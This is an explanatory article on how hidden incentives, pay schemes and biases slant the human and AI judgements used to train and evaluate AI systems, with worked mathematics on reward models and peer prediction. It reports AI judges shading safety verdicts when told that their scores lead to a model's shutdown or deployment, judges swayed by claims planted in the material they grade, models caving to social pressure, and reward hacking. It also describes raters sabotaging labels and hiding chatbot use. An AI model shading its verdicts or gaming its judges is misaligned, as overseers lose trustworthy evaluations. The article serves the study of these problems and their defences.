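# Hidden incentives in the judgements that train and score AI systems

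## How judgements train and score AI systems, and how a hidden incentive changes them

Companies that build AI systems depend on judgements both to train them and to evaluate them. A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of writing. It can continue a piece of text, but it does not reliably answer questions. People then compare its answers, and its developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Once the system is finished, other people and programs judge it again, either by ranking it against its rivals or by testing it and reporting whether it is safe to release.

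A judge is a person, organisation or AI model that gives a verdict on an AI system's output. The verdict can be a label, a score, a vote or a written report. Most people who rely on verdicts cannot see whether the judge stood to gain from a particular result through a payment, a job offer or a bet. A hidden incentive is a gain or loss for the judge that depends on the verdict and that the people relying on the verdict do not know about. A verdict is slanted if it differs from the one the same judge would have given without the incentive.

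### From one comparison to a trained system

Training on people's preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects human preferences and trains a second model to predict them, and finally tunes the language model so that its answers score well with the second model.

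Each judgement is made at the middle step, when a rater, meaning a person paid to label or compare AI outputs, reads a question and two answers, A and B, and clicks on the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably pick the better of two, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The comparison is then stored as the question, the winner and the loser. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, such datasets often include timestamps, sometimes a rater's ID, and usually nothing about the conditions under which the rater worked. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce this data for the most popular chatbots.

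The second model is the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and gives out one number, s. The developer fits those numbers to the raters' choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five to both leaves it unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives the score gap that matches any observed share p of raters who choose A: s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

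Suppose 60% of raters honestly prefer A. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Now let 10% of the raters always choose B, whichever they prefer. The other 90% split as before, so A wins 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the comparisons and the gap falls to ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16, less than half its original size. If one rater in six always chooses B, A wins exactly half the time and the gap is zero.

In the last step, the developer tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point so that it does not drift into nonsense that happens to score well. In the ideal result set out by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is A's score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is small, a modest gap in scores becomes a large difference in behaviour. The last column below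 assumes λ = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, and a language model that began with even odds of giving either answer.

| Raters who always choose B | Comparisons A wins | Score gap | Odds of A against B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 0.41 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 5% | 57% | 0.28 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 2.2 to 1 |
| one in six | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 | 0.4 to 1 |

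If a share p of honest raters prefers one answer, and slanted raters always choose the other, the vote is tied when slanted raters make up 1 − 1/(2p) of all raters. That is 44% when p is 90%, but only one in eleven when p is 55%, so close comparisons are easier to overturn.

These figures assume that the reward model fits one pair of answers perfectly. A real reward model fits many pairs at once and will fit some of them poorly. That can weaken the effect, but it can also spread it to other answers. If the slanted raters consistently favour a recognisable feature, the reward model may learn to score that feature highly in answers no slanted rater saw.

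Collecting more data does not remove a slant in raters' judgements. Random errors largely cancel as labels accumulate, and even careless raters do limited harm. If the 10% in the example had tossed a coin, A would have won 59% of the time, the gap would have been 0.36, and no amount of coin-tossing could have put B ahead. A slant goes the same way every time, so it stays in the average. Hiring more raters from the same pool may not even remove the random error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 who share an employer and conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the slant is unchanged. The 0.1 is a guess, because nobody has measured the real correlation. The idea that distressing work shifts what raters reward is also still a hypothesis, but the same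 algebra applies if the slant comes from a bribe.

### Where else a verdict counts

Many developers now replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that grades AI systems' outputs. According to Lambert, preference data from AI models does about as well as human data in academic work, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In testing, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still write the questions and decide the correct answers.

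Sometimes the AI judge's score is itself the reward, with no reward model in between. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in *Judging the Judges* to measure how much the choice of judge matters. They trained the same small language model five times with the same written grading criteria, changing only the AI judge. On a test of medical questions, the five trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339, against 0.257 for the untrained model, so the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether the model was trained this way at all. Training with these judges also caused changes that nobody had asked for. After training under one judge, 97% of the model's answers hit a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before training, and the model scored worse on a subset of the test than it had untrained.

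Averaging the scores of two judges did not help much either. The result fell between the two, and it beat the better judge only after Liu and colleagues discarded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. Nothing suggests that any of these judges had a hidden incentive, but a judge's biases reach the trained system through its scores, and a hidden incentive would reach it the same way.

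Public rankings use votes instead of paid labels. Typically, a visitor puts a question to two unnamed chatbots, reads both answers and votes, and the operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one. The first three columns of the table therefore also apply to rankings, with an organised bloc of voters in place of the slanted raters. Such a bloc harms customers and investors who read the ranking, but it harms the AI system itself only if the developer also trains on the votes.

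An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests or audits an AI developer's systems but does not belong to the developer. There may be only one evaluator and one report, so if that report is slanted, there are no honest ones to dilute it, as there might be when many people's judgements are pooled.

### Four kinds of hidden incentive

The simplest hidden incentive is payment for a particular verdict. Someone who wants A to win gives the judge money, or an equivalent benefit, to find that A beats B. There is usually a transaction that an investigator could in principle find.

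Pay can also bias verdicts when nobody wants it to, because it rewards something other than accuracy. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns more by hurrying, and the quickest way to hurry is to follow a rule of thumb. Always choosing the left-hand answer does little harm if the developer shuffles the order, because the choice between the two answers is then random. Always choosing the longer answer does more harm, because length is a property of the answer itself and the reward model can learn to reward it. Rawat argues that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the terms on which a platform collects their feedback determine which preferences it observes. Economists have proposed remedies, including peer prediction, which scores judges against one another when nobody knows the true answer.

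A judge can have a stake in the outcome even if nobody pays for a particular verdict and the judge's wage is well designed. An evaluator may hope for another contract, or need the developer's goodwill to get early access to its next system. A member of the evaluator's staff may want to work for the developer one day. A voter may have bet on which company will top the ranking at the end of the month. All of them gain from what the verdict leads to, but they may never discuss it with the party that benefits, so there may be no deal to uncover. The stake need not be financial. A rater may misreport their preferences to pull the finished system towards their own tastes, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single labeler who does this can ruin the output of an existing training method.

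Even when nobody is paying for a verdict and an AI judge has nothing to win, its training can leave it disposed to change its verdicts according to their consequences. From outside, this looks much like an incentive. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges grade the same 1,520 answers with and without one extra sentence about what the scores would mean for the system under review. Most of the shifts were a few percentage points, but in the most extreme case one judge's rate of "unsafe" labels on subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. That judge had been told that high scores would put the system in front of millions of users, which should have made a judge that weighed consequences stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained habit of avoiding conflict, though that explanation is tentative. Whatever the cause, this kind of bias need not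 follow anyone's interests in a sensible way.

Many wrong verdicts involve no hidden incentive. Raters misread questions, and a competent evaluator can pick an unsuitable test. Such honest errors may be systematic, as when raters prefer flattering answers. Lambert counts this preference among the subtle biases that pass from preference data into the finished model.

Other judges are misled by the material in front of them and gain nothing from their errors. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing only the style of an answer, and not its meaning, can raise the score an AI judge gives it. The experiments in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted claims about the correct verdict into what AI judges read, and the judges were swayed most by a flat assertion from an apparent expert. The effect was about half as strong when the claim was inside the record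 of the work under review, which is where a dishonest contestant would have to hide it. When a system in training stumbles on such a weakness by itself and gets high scores without doing the task, this is usually called reward hacking.

An experiment can in principle distinguish an incentive from a fooled judge or an honest error. The experimenter keeps the output fixed and changes what the judge gains or what the verdict will lead to. If the verdict changes, something is acting as an incentive. If it changes only with the style of the text or a planted claim, the judge has been fooled. If it is wrong under every condition, honest error is the most likely explanation. This test takes an afternoon with an AI judge. It is much harder with a person, because the experimenter has to know about the gain before they can vary it.

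### When shading a verdict pays

To shade a verdict is to slant it knowingly. Whether a judge who thinks only of costs and benefits will do so comes down to one inequality. Let b be the benefit from the slanted verdict, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty that follows, and c the judge's own cost of lying, which covers both a bad conscience and the trouble of making the verdict look plausible. The judge shades when

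b > p × F + c

Suppose b = 50, F = 500 and c = 10, in any currency. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the right-hand side is 25 + 10 = 35. Shading pays because that cost is less than the 50 it brings in. At a chance of 10%, the right-hand side is 50 + 10 = 60, so shading doesn't pay. The break-even chance is p = (50 − 10)/500, or 8%. If a caught judge also has to hand back the benefit, it falls to about 7.3%.

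Here p is the chance of being caught as the judge perceives it, so a check that judges haven't heard of doesn't deter them, however thorough it is. The penalty also can't exceed what the judge has to lose, which for a casual rater may be an account and some unpaid earnings. If those are worth 100 instead of 500, the perceived chance of being caught has to reach 40% before honesty is the better choice.

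The inequality covers the other human cases with small changes. For a rater who hurries, b is the extra pay per hour and c is close to nothing, because clicking fast hardly feels like lying. For an evaluator who hopes for a future contract, b is the contract's value multiplied by how much the verdict changes the chance of getting it. If the contract is worth 1,000 and the verdict changes that chance by five percentage points, b is again 50. The inequality does not apply to an AI judge's learned leaning, because the judge receives no benefit and has no savings to lose.

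The inequality also suggests that slanted verdicts are most likely when two answers are almost equally good. A verdict for the worse answer then looks like an ordinary difference of opinion, which lowers p, and takes little effort to justify, which lowers c. One slanted rater in eleven can overturn these same close comparisons.

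## Checking paid human raters when there is no answer key

Most of the comparisons that raters make have no known correct answer. When a rater chooses which of two condolence letters reads better, the developer has no answer to check the choice against, and a rater who clicked at random leaves the same kind of record as one who read both letters carefully. Planted test items help only where somebody already knows the right label. For other comparisons, the developer has to consider what behavior its pay encourages and then compare raters with one another.

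### Hiring, pay and shortcuts

Developers usually reach raters through labelling firms. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes how one such firm, Mercor, recruited an out-of-work writer, given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer questioned her about her CV. She signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer, then joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, with ideal answers and lists of what makes an answer ideal. Managers referred only to "the client", so she did not know whose model she was training. The project stopped two days later. Mercor then offered her a project grading conversations between a chatbot and its users, with 45 minutes' notice of a Sunday evening briefing, and she worked until she had to sleep.

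The advertisement Katya first noticed promised at least $45 an hour, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions pay above $50 on some assignments. Other raters work on worse terms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics.

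Crowdsourcing sites often pay raters by the task. At $1.50 per comparison, a rater who spends six minutes on each earns $15 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $45. The faster rater loses nothing unless somebody notices the difference in quality, which is hard without an answer key. Hourly pay removes the gain from hurrying, but a quota brings the pressure back. A firm that expects thirty comparisons an hour in effect allows two minutes for each.

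A firm that worries about quality might pay raters a bonus for agreeing with each other. Say 70% of raters prefer answer A, and each rater earns extra for matching one other rater picked at random. A rater who prefers B and has guessed the split collects the bonus 30% of the time by choosing B and 70% of the time by choosing A. If half of the raters who prefer B choose A instead, A's share rises from 70% to 85%, and the score gap that the reward model learns roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. The data now exaggerate how popular A is. Dropping raters who often disagree with their colleagues gives raters the same reason to conform, even without a bonus. Agreement checks also miss any bias that raters share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, because raters who lean the same way agree with each other.

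The easiest way to produce fast, conventional answers is now to ask a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) includes accounts of the practice from three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. One told Cox that colleagues use AI "all the time" and are constantly fired for it. Another shared what they presented as a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

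Raters have also explained why they use chatbots for their work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays interviews from New Scientist. A rater under the name Alice felt no guilt and said that only the most careless get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual mannerisms. Carol was terrified of losing her income, so she had a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, and later she ran everything through one. Bob broke the rule against chatbots himself before he was promoted to a job catching others. His employer's software took screenshots at random times, and open browser tabs and even desktop folder names gave people away.

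None of these accounts gives a rate. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site used language models to write summaries. Writing a summary takes longer than clicking on one of two answers, so workers were probably more tempted to use a model for it.

The internal documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which they describe as unreliable, and to look at the overall pattern of a rater's work. Signs of AI use include repeated words, telltale punctuation and very quick completion. The documents also forbid reviewers to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could use the explanation to hide better. When a rater only picks A or B, speed is the only one of these signs left, and a rater can disguise it by copying a chatbot's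 choice and then waiting.

The threat of dismissal is also weaker than it looks. A rater who is caught loses future work on the project, but Alice complained that projects end without warning anyway. Katya's first project would have been worth two days of pay. The penalty F in the inequality for shading a verdict is therefore small, whatever the contract forbids.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

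A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox of a different motive, which was to sabotage them. This person sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst output, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That doubt is reasonable if the developer pools all the clicks, but a single rater can influence the result much more when the developer tries to respect differences between raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then train the model to maximize the group's average satisfaction. One of its examples has two raters and two possible answers, described by two numbered features. These could be plain wording and detail, in which case rater 1 cares only about plain wording and rater 2 only about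 detail.

| | Plain wording | Detail | Worth to rater 1 | Worth to rater 2 | Total, both honest | Total, rater 1 lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When both raters are honest, A has the higher total and the developer trains the model to give it. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike detail as strongly as they like plain wording, their reported value for A becomes 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The total for A drops to 0.50, and B wins. Rater 1's real satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.50 to 0.

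This kind of exaggeration still works with more raters, and the proof that one rater can ruin the result depends on it. The dishonest rater claims a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about. Because the other raters report no preference about that feature, their data doesn't offset the claim, which can shift the total towards answers that happen to have the feature and that the dishonest rater likes for other reasons.

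A developer might want a strategyproof method, meaning one under which no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The paper proves that with k raters, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, which is 1% with a hundred raters. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a rule that leaves voters nothing to gain from lying must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If it always follows one of ten raters, the other nine may want the opposite. If it can only choose between two options, both may be bad for everyone.

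This result is a worst case, and its proof needs raters who disagree sharply. The proposed method avoids it by adding assumptions and using a median. Suppose three raters put weights of 1, 2 and 6 on some feature. The average is 3 and the median is 2. If the third rater claims 60, the average jumps to 21 while the median stays at 2. That rater can move the median only by reporting a weight below 2, which lowers it when they want it higher. The method estimates every rater's weights, takes the median for each feature separately, allows for uncertainty in the estimates, and chooses the model with the best result in the worst plausible case.

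Raters can still gain by lying because the estimates are imperfect. The upper limit on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of labels per rater, so quadrupling the labels halves it. Hiring more raters brings the median closer to the average, but another part of the possible loss grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. A developer that doubles its raters therefore needs four times as many labels from each of them to keep that part constant.

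The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The developer must know who gave each label, and preference datasets often lack reliable rater IDs. It must also be able to vary each feature of the model's answers independently, which seems doubtful for pairs such as detail and length. The guarantee also covers only one rater lying alone. If a bloc of 20% all report the same extreme weight, the median moves from the middle of the honest raters to about their 37th or 63rd percentile. An average would move much further, but somebody could still pay raters to shift the median this way. The paper contains proofs and no experiments, so it doesn't show how real raters would respond.

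### Asking raters to explain their choices

Another check is to ask raters afterwards why they preferred an answer. A careless or dishonest rater might struggle to defend a choice they never really made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested something close to this using choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and sees whether they notice.

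Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, all with an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work. Each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After 10 of the pairs, a second page showed only the answer the person had chosen and asked for a reason. In four of those 10 cases, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

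Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

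The 182 cases were probably not all blindness. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people gave reasons that fitted their original answer, even though the other one was on the screen. Another 71 were so vague that they could have fitted either. Only 42, about a fifth of the 200, clearly defended the swapped answer. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had probably noticed and said nothing.

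When raters didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, the explanations they wrote were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater meant the choice, and raters might not notice if a labelling firm altered their labels afterwards. The experiment was small, AI models classified the explanations, and the second page never showed both answers side by side, whereas professional labelling software often does. Workers who label for a living may also notice more swaps.

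Replacing the raters with AI judges did not solve the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had first given only their choice, without reasons they could reread, the acceptance rate of one of the nine rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Social pressure was far more effective. The typical model gave way 91% of the time when told that the experimenter thought the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider.

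### Why ordinary accuracy barely moves

An unnoticed swap on a page of explanations does not put a wrong label into the training data, because the site had already recorded the real choice. Wu also tested how much harm wrong labels do when they are in the training data. Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after randomly reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, then tested each model on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

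Developers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, but training also uses the size of the gap between the scores. Reversing labels at random shrinks this gap long before it changes which answer scores higher. If 80% of raters prefer A and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, A's recorded share becomes 0.8 − 0.6s. That stays above one half until s reaches 50%, so a perfectly fitted reward model would rank A first at any smaller s. The table shows the gap in this idealised case alongside the loss of accuracy that Wu measured in a small reward model with 86 million parameters.

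| Labels reversed | Score gap if 80% prefer A | Accuracy lost in Wu's small model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.39 | none |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

In the idealised case, the gap halves when 22% of the labels are wrong. Wu found that the average gap halved at 16.3% in the small model and at 32.6% in a model with two billion parameters. Under the rule that training multiplies the odds by exp(gap/λ), halving the gap replaces the multiplier with its square root, so odds of 7.6 to 1 would become about 2.8 to 1. A developer who saw accuracy fall by two or three points would have little reason to suspect that the gap had halved.

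Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose among answers. For each of 200 questions, a language model wrote 64 answers, the damaged reward model chose the one it scored highest, and the undamaged reward model graded that choice. With half of the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer watching those scores. Because the reversed labels left it no useful information to learn from, the small model ranked answers mainly by length.

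Random reversals are a fairly gentle test. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in quality, the signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Close comparisons are also where a rater has the least to lose by slanting a verdict. Wu's test set was clean, which a real developer cannot assume. If the same slanted raters label both the training data and the test data, a reward model that has learned their slant will score better on the test than one that hasn't.

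Damage of this size can in principle be detected by comparing a suspect reward model with one trained on clean labels. The comparison detected 20% corruption every time and 10% corruption about two times in three. But a developer with a large set of clean labels would have little need for the test. The percentages are also only a rough guide. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels in HH-RLHF are already noisy, and did not run the full training of a chatbot. Reward models at AI companies are usually bigger than either of the two here, and may tolerate more errors.

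### Scoring raters against each other

When nobody has the right answers, the only evidence left about a rater is how their labels relate to other raters' labels. Peer prediction scores raters on that relationship. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and others. They credit Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with a version that works when each rater answers many yes/no questions.

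Plain agreement will not do, for the same reason that agreement bonuses do not. Two raters who label everything "safe" without reading agree every time. Their agreement is uninformative, though, because they would agree just as often if one of them had been looking at a different item. The simplest useful score subtracts that part:

score = (how often two raters agree on the same item) − (how often one rater's label for one item matches the other's label for a different item)

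Suppose half the items in a set are safe and half are unsafe, and two honest raters each label items correctly 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. On the same item, they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. On two different items, their labels match 50% of the time, because each rater says "safe" half the time regardless of what the other says. The score is the difference between these two rates, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

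| Both raters | Same item | Different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| read carefully, right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| always say "safe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| copy the same AI model | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When half the items are safe and half are unsafe, the score is 2(a − ½)(b − ½), where a and b are the two raters' probabilities of being right. A rater who guesses at random has a = ½ and scores zero against any partner. Against a partner who is right 80% of the time, every ten extra points of accuracy raise the score by 0.06. If a rater who is also right 80% of the time takes money to pass half of the items they would honestly have called unsafe, they call 90% of the safe items safe, but also 60% of the unsafe ones, and their score against that partner falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

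Smaller biases are harder to detect. If the rater passes only one in twenty of those items, the score is 0.171. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues used, each labeler answered about 180 questions on average. With that many questions and one partner for each, the score has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish an honest rater from one who answers at random, but far too imprecise to detect occasional favouritism.

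The last row of the table shows the serious defect in this score. Two people who paste every item into the same chatbot get 0.50, nearly three times the honest score, even if the chatbot's labels are worthless, provided it labels about half the items "safe". Now suppose only one rater copies the chatbot, the other works honestly, and the chatbot's errors are independent of people's. The copier scores the same as an honest rater if the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and 0.24 if it is right 90% of the time. Paying raters by this score would push them towards chatbots.

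### Taking the AI's answers out of the score

Zhang and colleagues repair the score by having whoever ordered the labels also label the items with a language model. They then compute the score separately for each AI label, so each item is compared only with others that the model labelled the same way.

Among the items the AI labelled "safe", raters who copied the AI called every item safe. Two copiers therefore always agree, whether on the same item or on different items, and their score falls from 0.50 to zero. Honest raters can still score above zero, because some of those items are unsafe and careful readers tend to pick out the same ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, an honest rater says "safe" for 68% of the items in this group. Two honest raters still agree on the same item 68% of the time, and they match on different items at a rate of 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565. Their score is 0.68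 − 0.565 = 0.115, which is now higher than the copiers' score.

The honest score has fallen from 0.18 because the AI's labels already capture part of what honest raters know. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the honest score would be 0.034. The method's signal is therefore weakest where AI models label almost as well as anyone could. Zhang and colleagues intend it for tasks where human judgement is still the standard, such as personal preferences.

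Real labels often have more than two values. The preference data in the study run from 0, for "A is clearly better", to 4, for "B is clearly better". The method learns from the data which pairs of labels count as agreement. A pair counts if it appears on the same item more often than expected by chance among items with the same AI label. A large enough group of cheats could therefore distort what the method learns. The study proves that such a distortion cannot beat universal honesty, but only under its strongest assumptions.

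Those assumptions concern how well the developer's AI labels stand in for the ones the cheats used. Two conditions must hold approximately to deter every form of cheating, including working out an honest answer and then blending it with a chatbot's. First, once the developer's AI label is known, a cheat's AI label must give no further information about the truth. Second, once both the truth and the developer's label are known, two cheats' AI labels must be unrelated to each other. A weaker condition is enough to deter simpler cheats, who answer some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. After the adjustment, two careful people's labels must be more closely related than two AI labels, or than an AI label and a careful person's.

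Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions on two public collections of human labels. In one, crowd workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary labellers and two experts. They labelled the same items three times with each of five language models, including GPT-4. The strong conditions failed, because even two runs of the same model stayed related after adjusting for a third. The weak condition generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheats. Before the adjustment, GPT-4's labels in one dataset were more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other, but after it the experts' labels were more closely related.

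The repair can fail if the cheating raters use a different model from the developer's. Suppose two raters copy an AI whose labels match those of the developer's model 70% of the time. Among items that the developer's model calls "safe", the two raters always agree on the same item, while their labels for two different items match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Their score is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, well above the 0.115 that honest raters get. The developer has to guess which chatbots its raters use, or try several.

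To measure how well the score finds cheats, the researchers replaced some of the real labelers with simulated cheats that either copied a language model, answered at random, or gave the most common label nine times out of ten. They reported the chance that a randomly chosen genuine labeler outscores a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cheats in these figures copied GPT-4, which also supplied the developer's labels.

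| Data | Plain agreement | Score without AI labels | Score with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The AI labels raise the score by one or two points on average on the comments, and by fifteen on preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. The gain is larger in the worst tenth of the mixtures of cheats that the researchers tried. There, the score without AI labels fell to 0.43 on preferences, which means it ranked cheats above honest people more often than not, while the score with AI labels stayed at 0.77. Developers usually don't need to label every item, because AI labels for half of them were enough to beat the score without AI labels in all but one of the combinations tested.

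The human data were real, but every known cheat was simulated, and the comparison counts the original workers as honest although some may have been cheating. At a chance of 0.85, a cheat still outscores a genuine labeler in about one pairing in seven, and the researchers note that some real workers scored below the average cheat. The five models were all old by 2026. Better models would leave less for honest raters to add, as in the example with 95% accuracy, and nobody has published the same test with the chatbots that raters use now.

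This method handles a paid bloc less well than a crowd of copiers. Suppose some raters take money to prefer company X's answers and can recognise them by their style. The labelling software shuffles which answer appears on the left, so these raters choose "left" about half the time, and they agree with each other on every item. If X's answers are better than the alternative about half the time, a bloc member scores 0.50 against another member and zero against an honest rater. With random partners and the simple score, bloc members outscore honest raters once they make up about 26% of the pool. Adjusting for AI labels lowers honest raters' scores but not the bloc's, which reduces that threshold to about 19%.

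## Testing whether an AI judge leans because of what its verdict leads to

An AI judge can grade the same answer twice with no memory of the first time, so a tester can change only what the verdict will lead to and count the verdicts that change.

### The paired test

1. Collect a set of outputs and freeze it, so that nobody can rewrite or drop an item after seeing verdicts.
2. Have the judge grade every item under neutral instructions.
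3. Have it grade every item again, in a fresh conversation, with one sentence added about the consequences, for example that systems with low scores will be shut down.
4. Compare the two verdicts on each item.

Let v be 1 if the judge labels an item unsafe and 0 if it labels the item safe. Over N items, the verdict shift in percentage points is

ΔV = (100 / N) × sum over all items of (v with the sentence − v without it)

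A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. Because the test compares each item with itself, the difficulty of the items alone can't produce a shift.

A shift can still arise by chance, since many judges change some of their verdicts when they see the same items twice. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, uses only the items whose verdict changed. Suppose b items went from unsafe to safe and c items went from safe to unsafe. If the added sentence made no difference, each change was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. That probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

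In each row of the table below, the judge graded 150 answers and called 50 unsafe without the sentence and 36 with it, a shift of −9.3 percentage points.

| Unsafe to safe (b) | Safe to unsafe (c) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 22 | 8 | 0.016 |
| 32 | 18 | 0.065 |

In the last row the judge changed a third of its verdicts, and coin tosses would split that unevenly about one time in fifteen.

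Detecting a small shift takes a large set of items. If one verdict in ten differs between the two runs, a tester needs about 870 items for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points. The set should include many borderline cases, because a judge is unlikely to change its verdict on an answer that is plainly safe.

A low p-value shows that the added text changed the verdicts, but the text may have done so for reasons unrelated to the consequence. A careful tester therefore adds two more runs. The first repeats the neutral instructions to measure how many verdicts change when the instructions stay the same. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests AI judges with misleading cues, makes a similar correction by counting only changes beyond those expected by chance. The second run adds an equally long and urgent sentence that mentions no consequence. If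 the verdicts shift as far as before, the judge is reacting to the urgency. The size of the shift matters as well as the p-value, because even a handful of changes is significant when a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts.

### Three judges and 18,240 verdicts

In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta and colleagues ran the paired test on 1,520 answers. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two public test sets of requests for harmful help, and MT-Bench, a public test set of ordinary questions. Each set supplied good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and subtly harmful answers. On a question about household chemicals, the subtly harmful answer explained which products react with each other and left out the safety warnings.

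Three models acted as judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each graded all 1,520 answers under four different sets of instructions, giving 18,240 verdicts in total. The first set was neutral. The other three each told the judge about one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down for good, or high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

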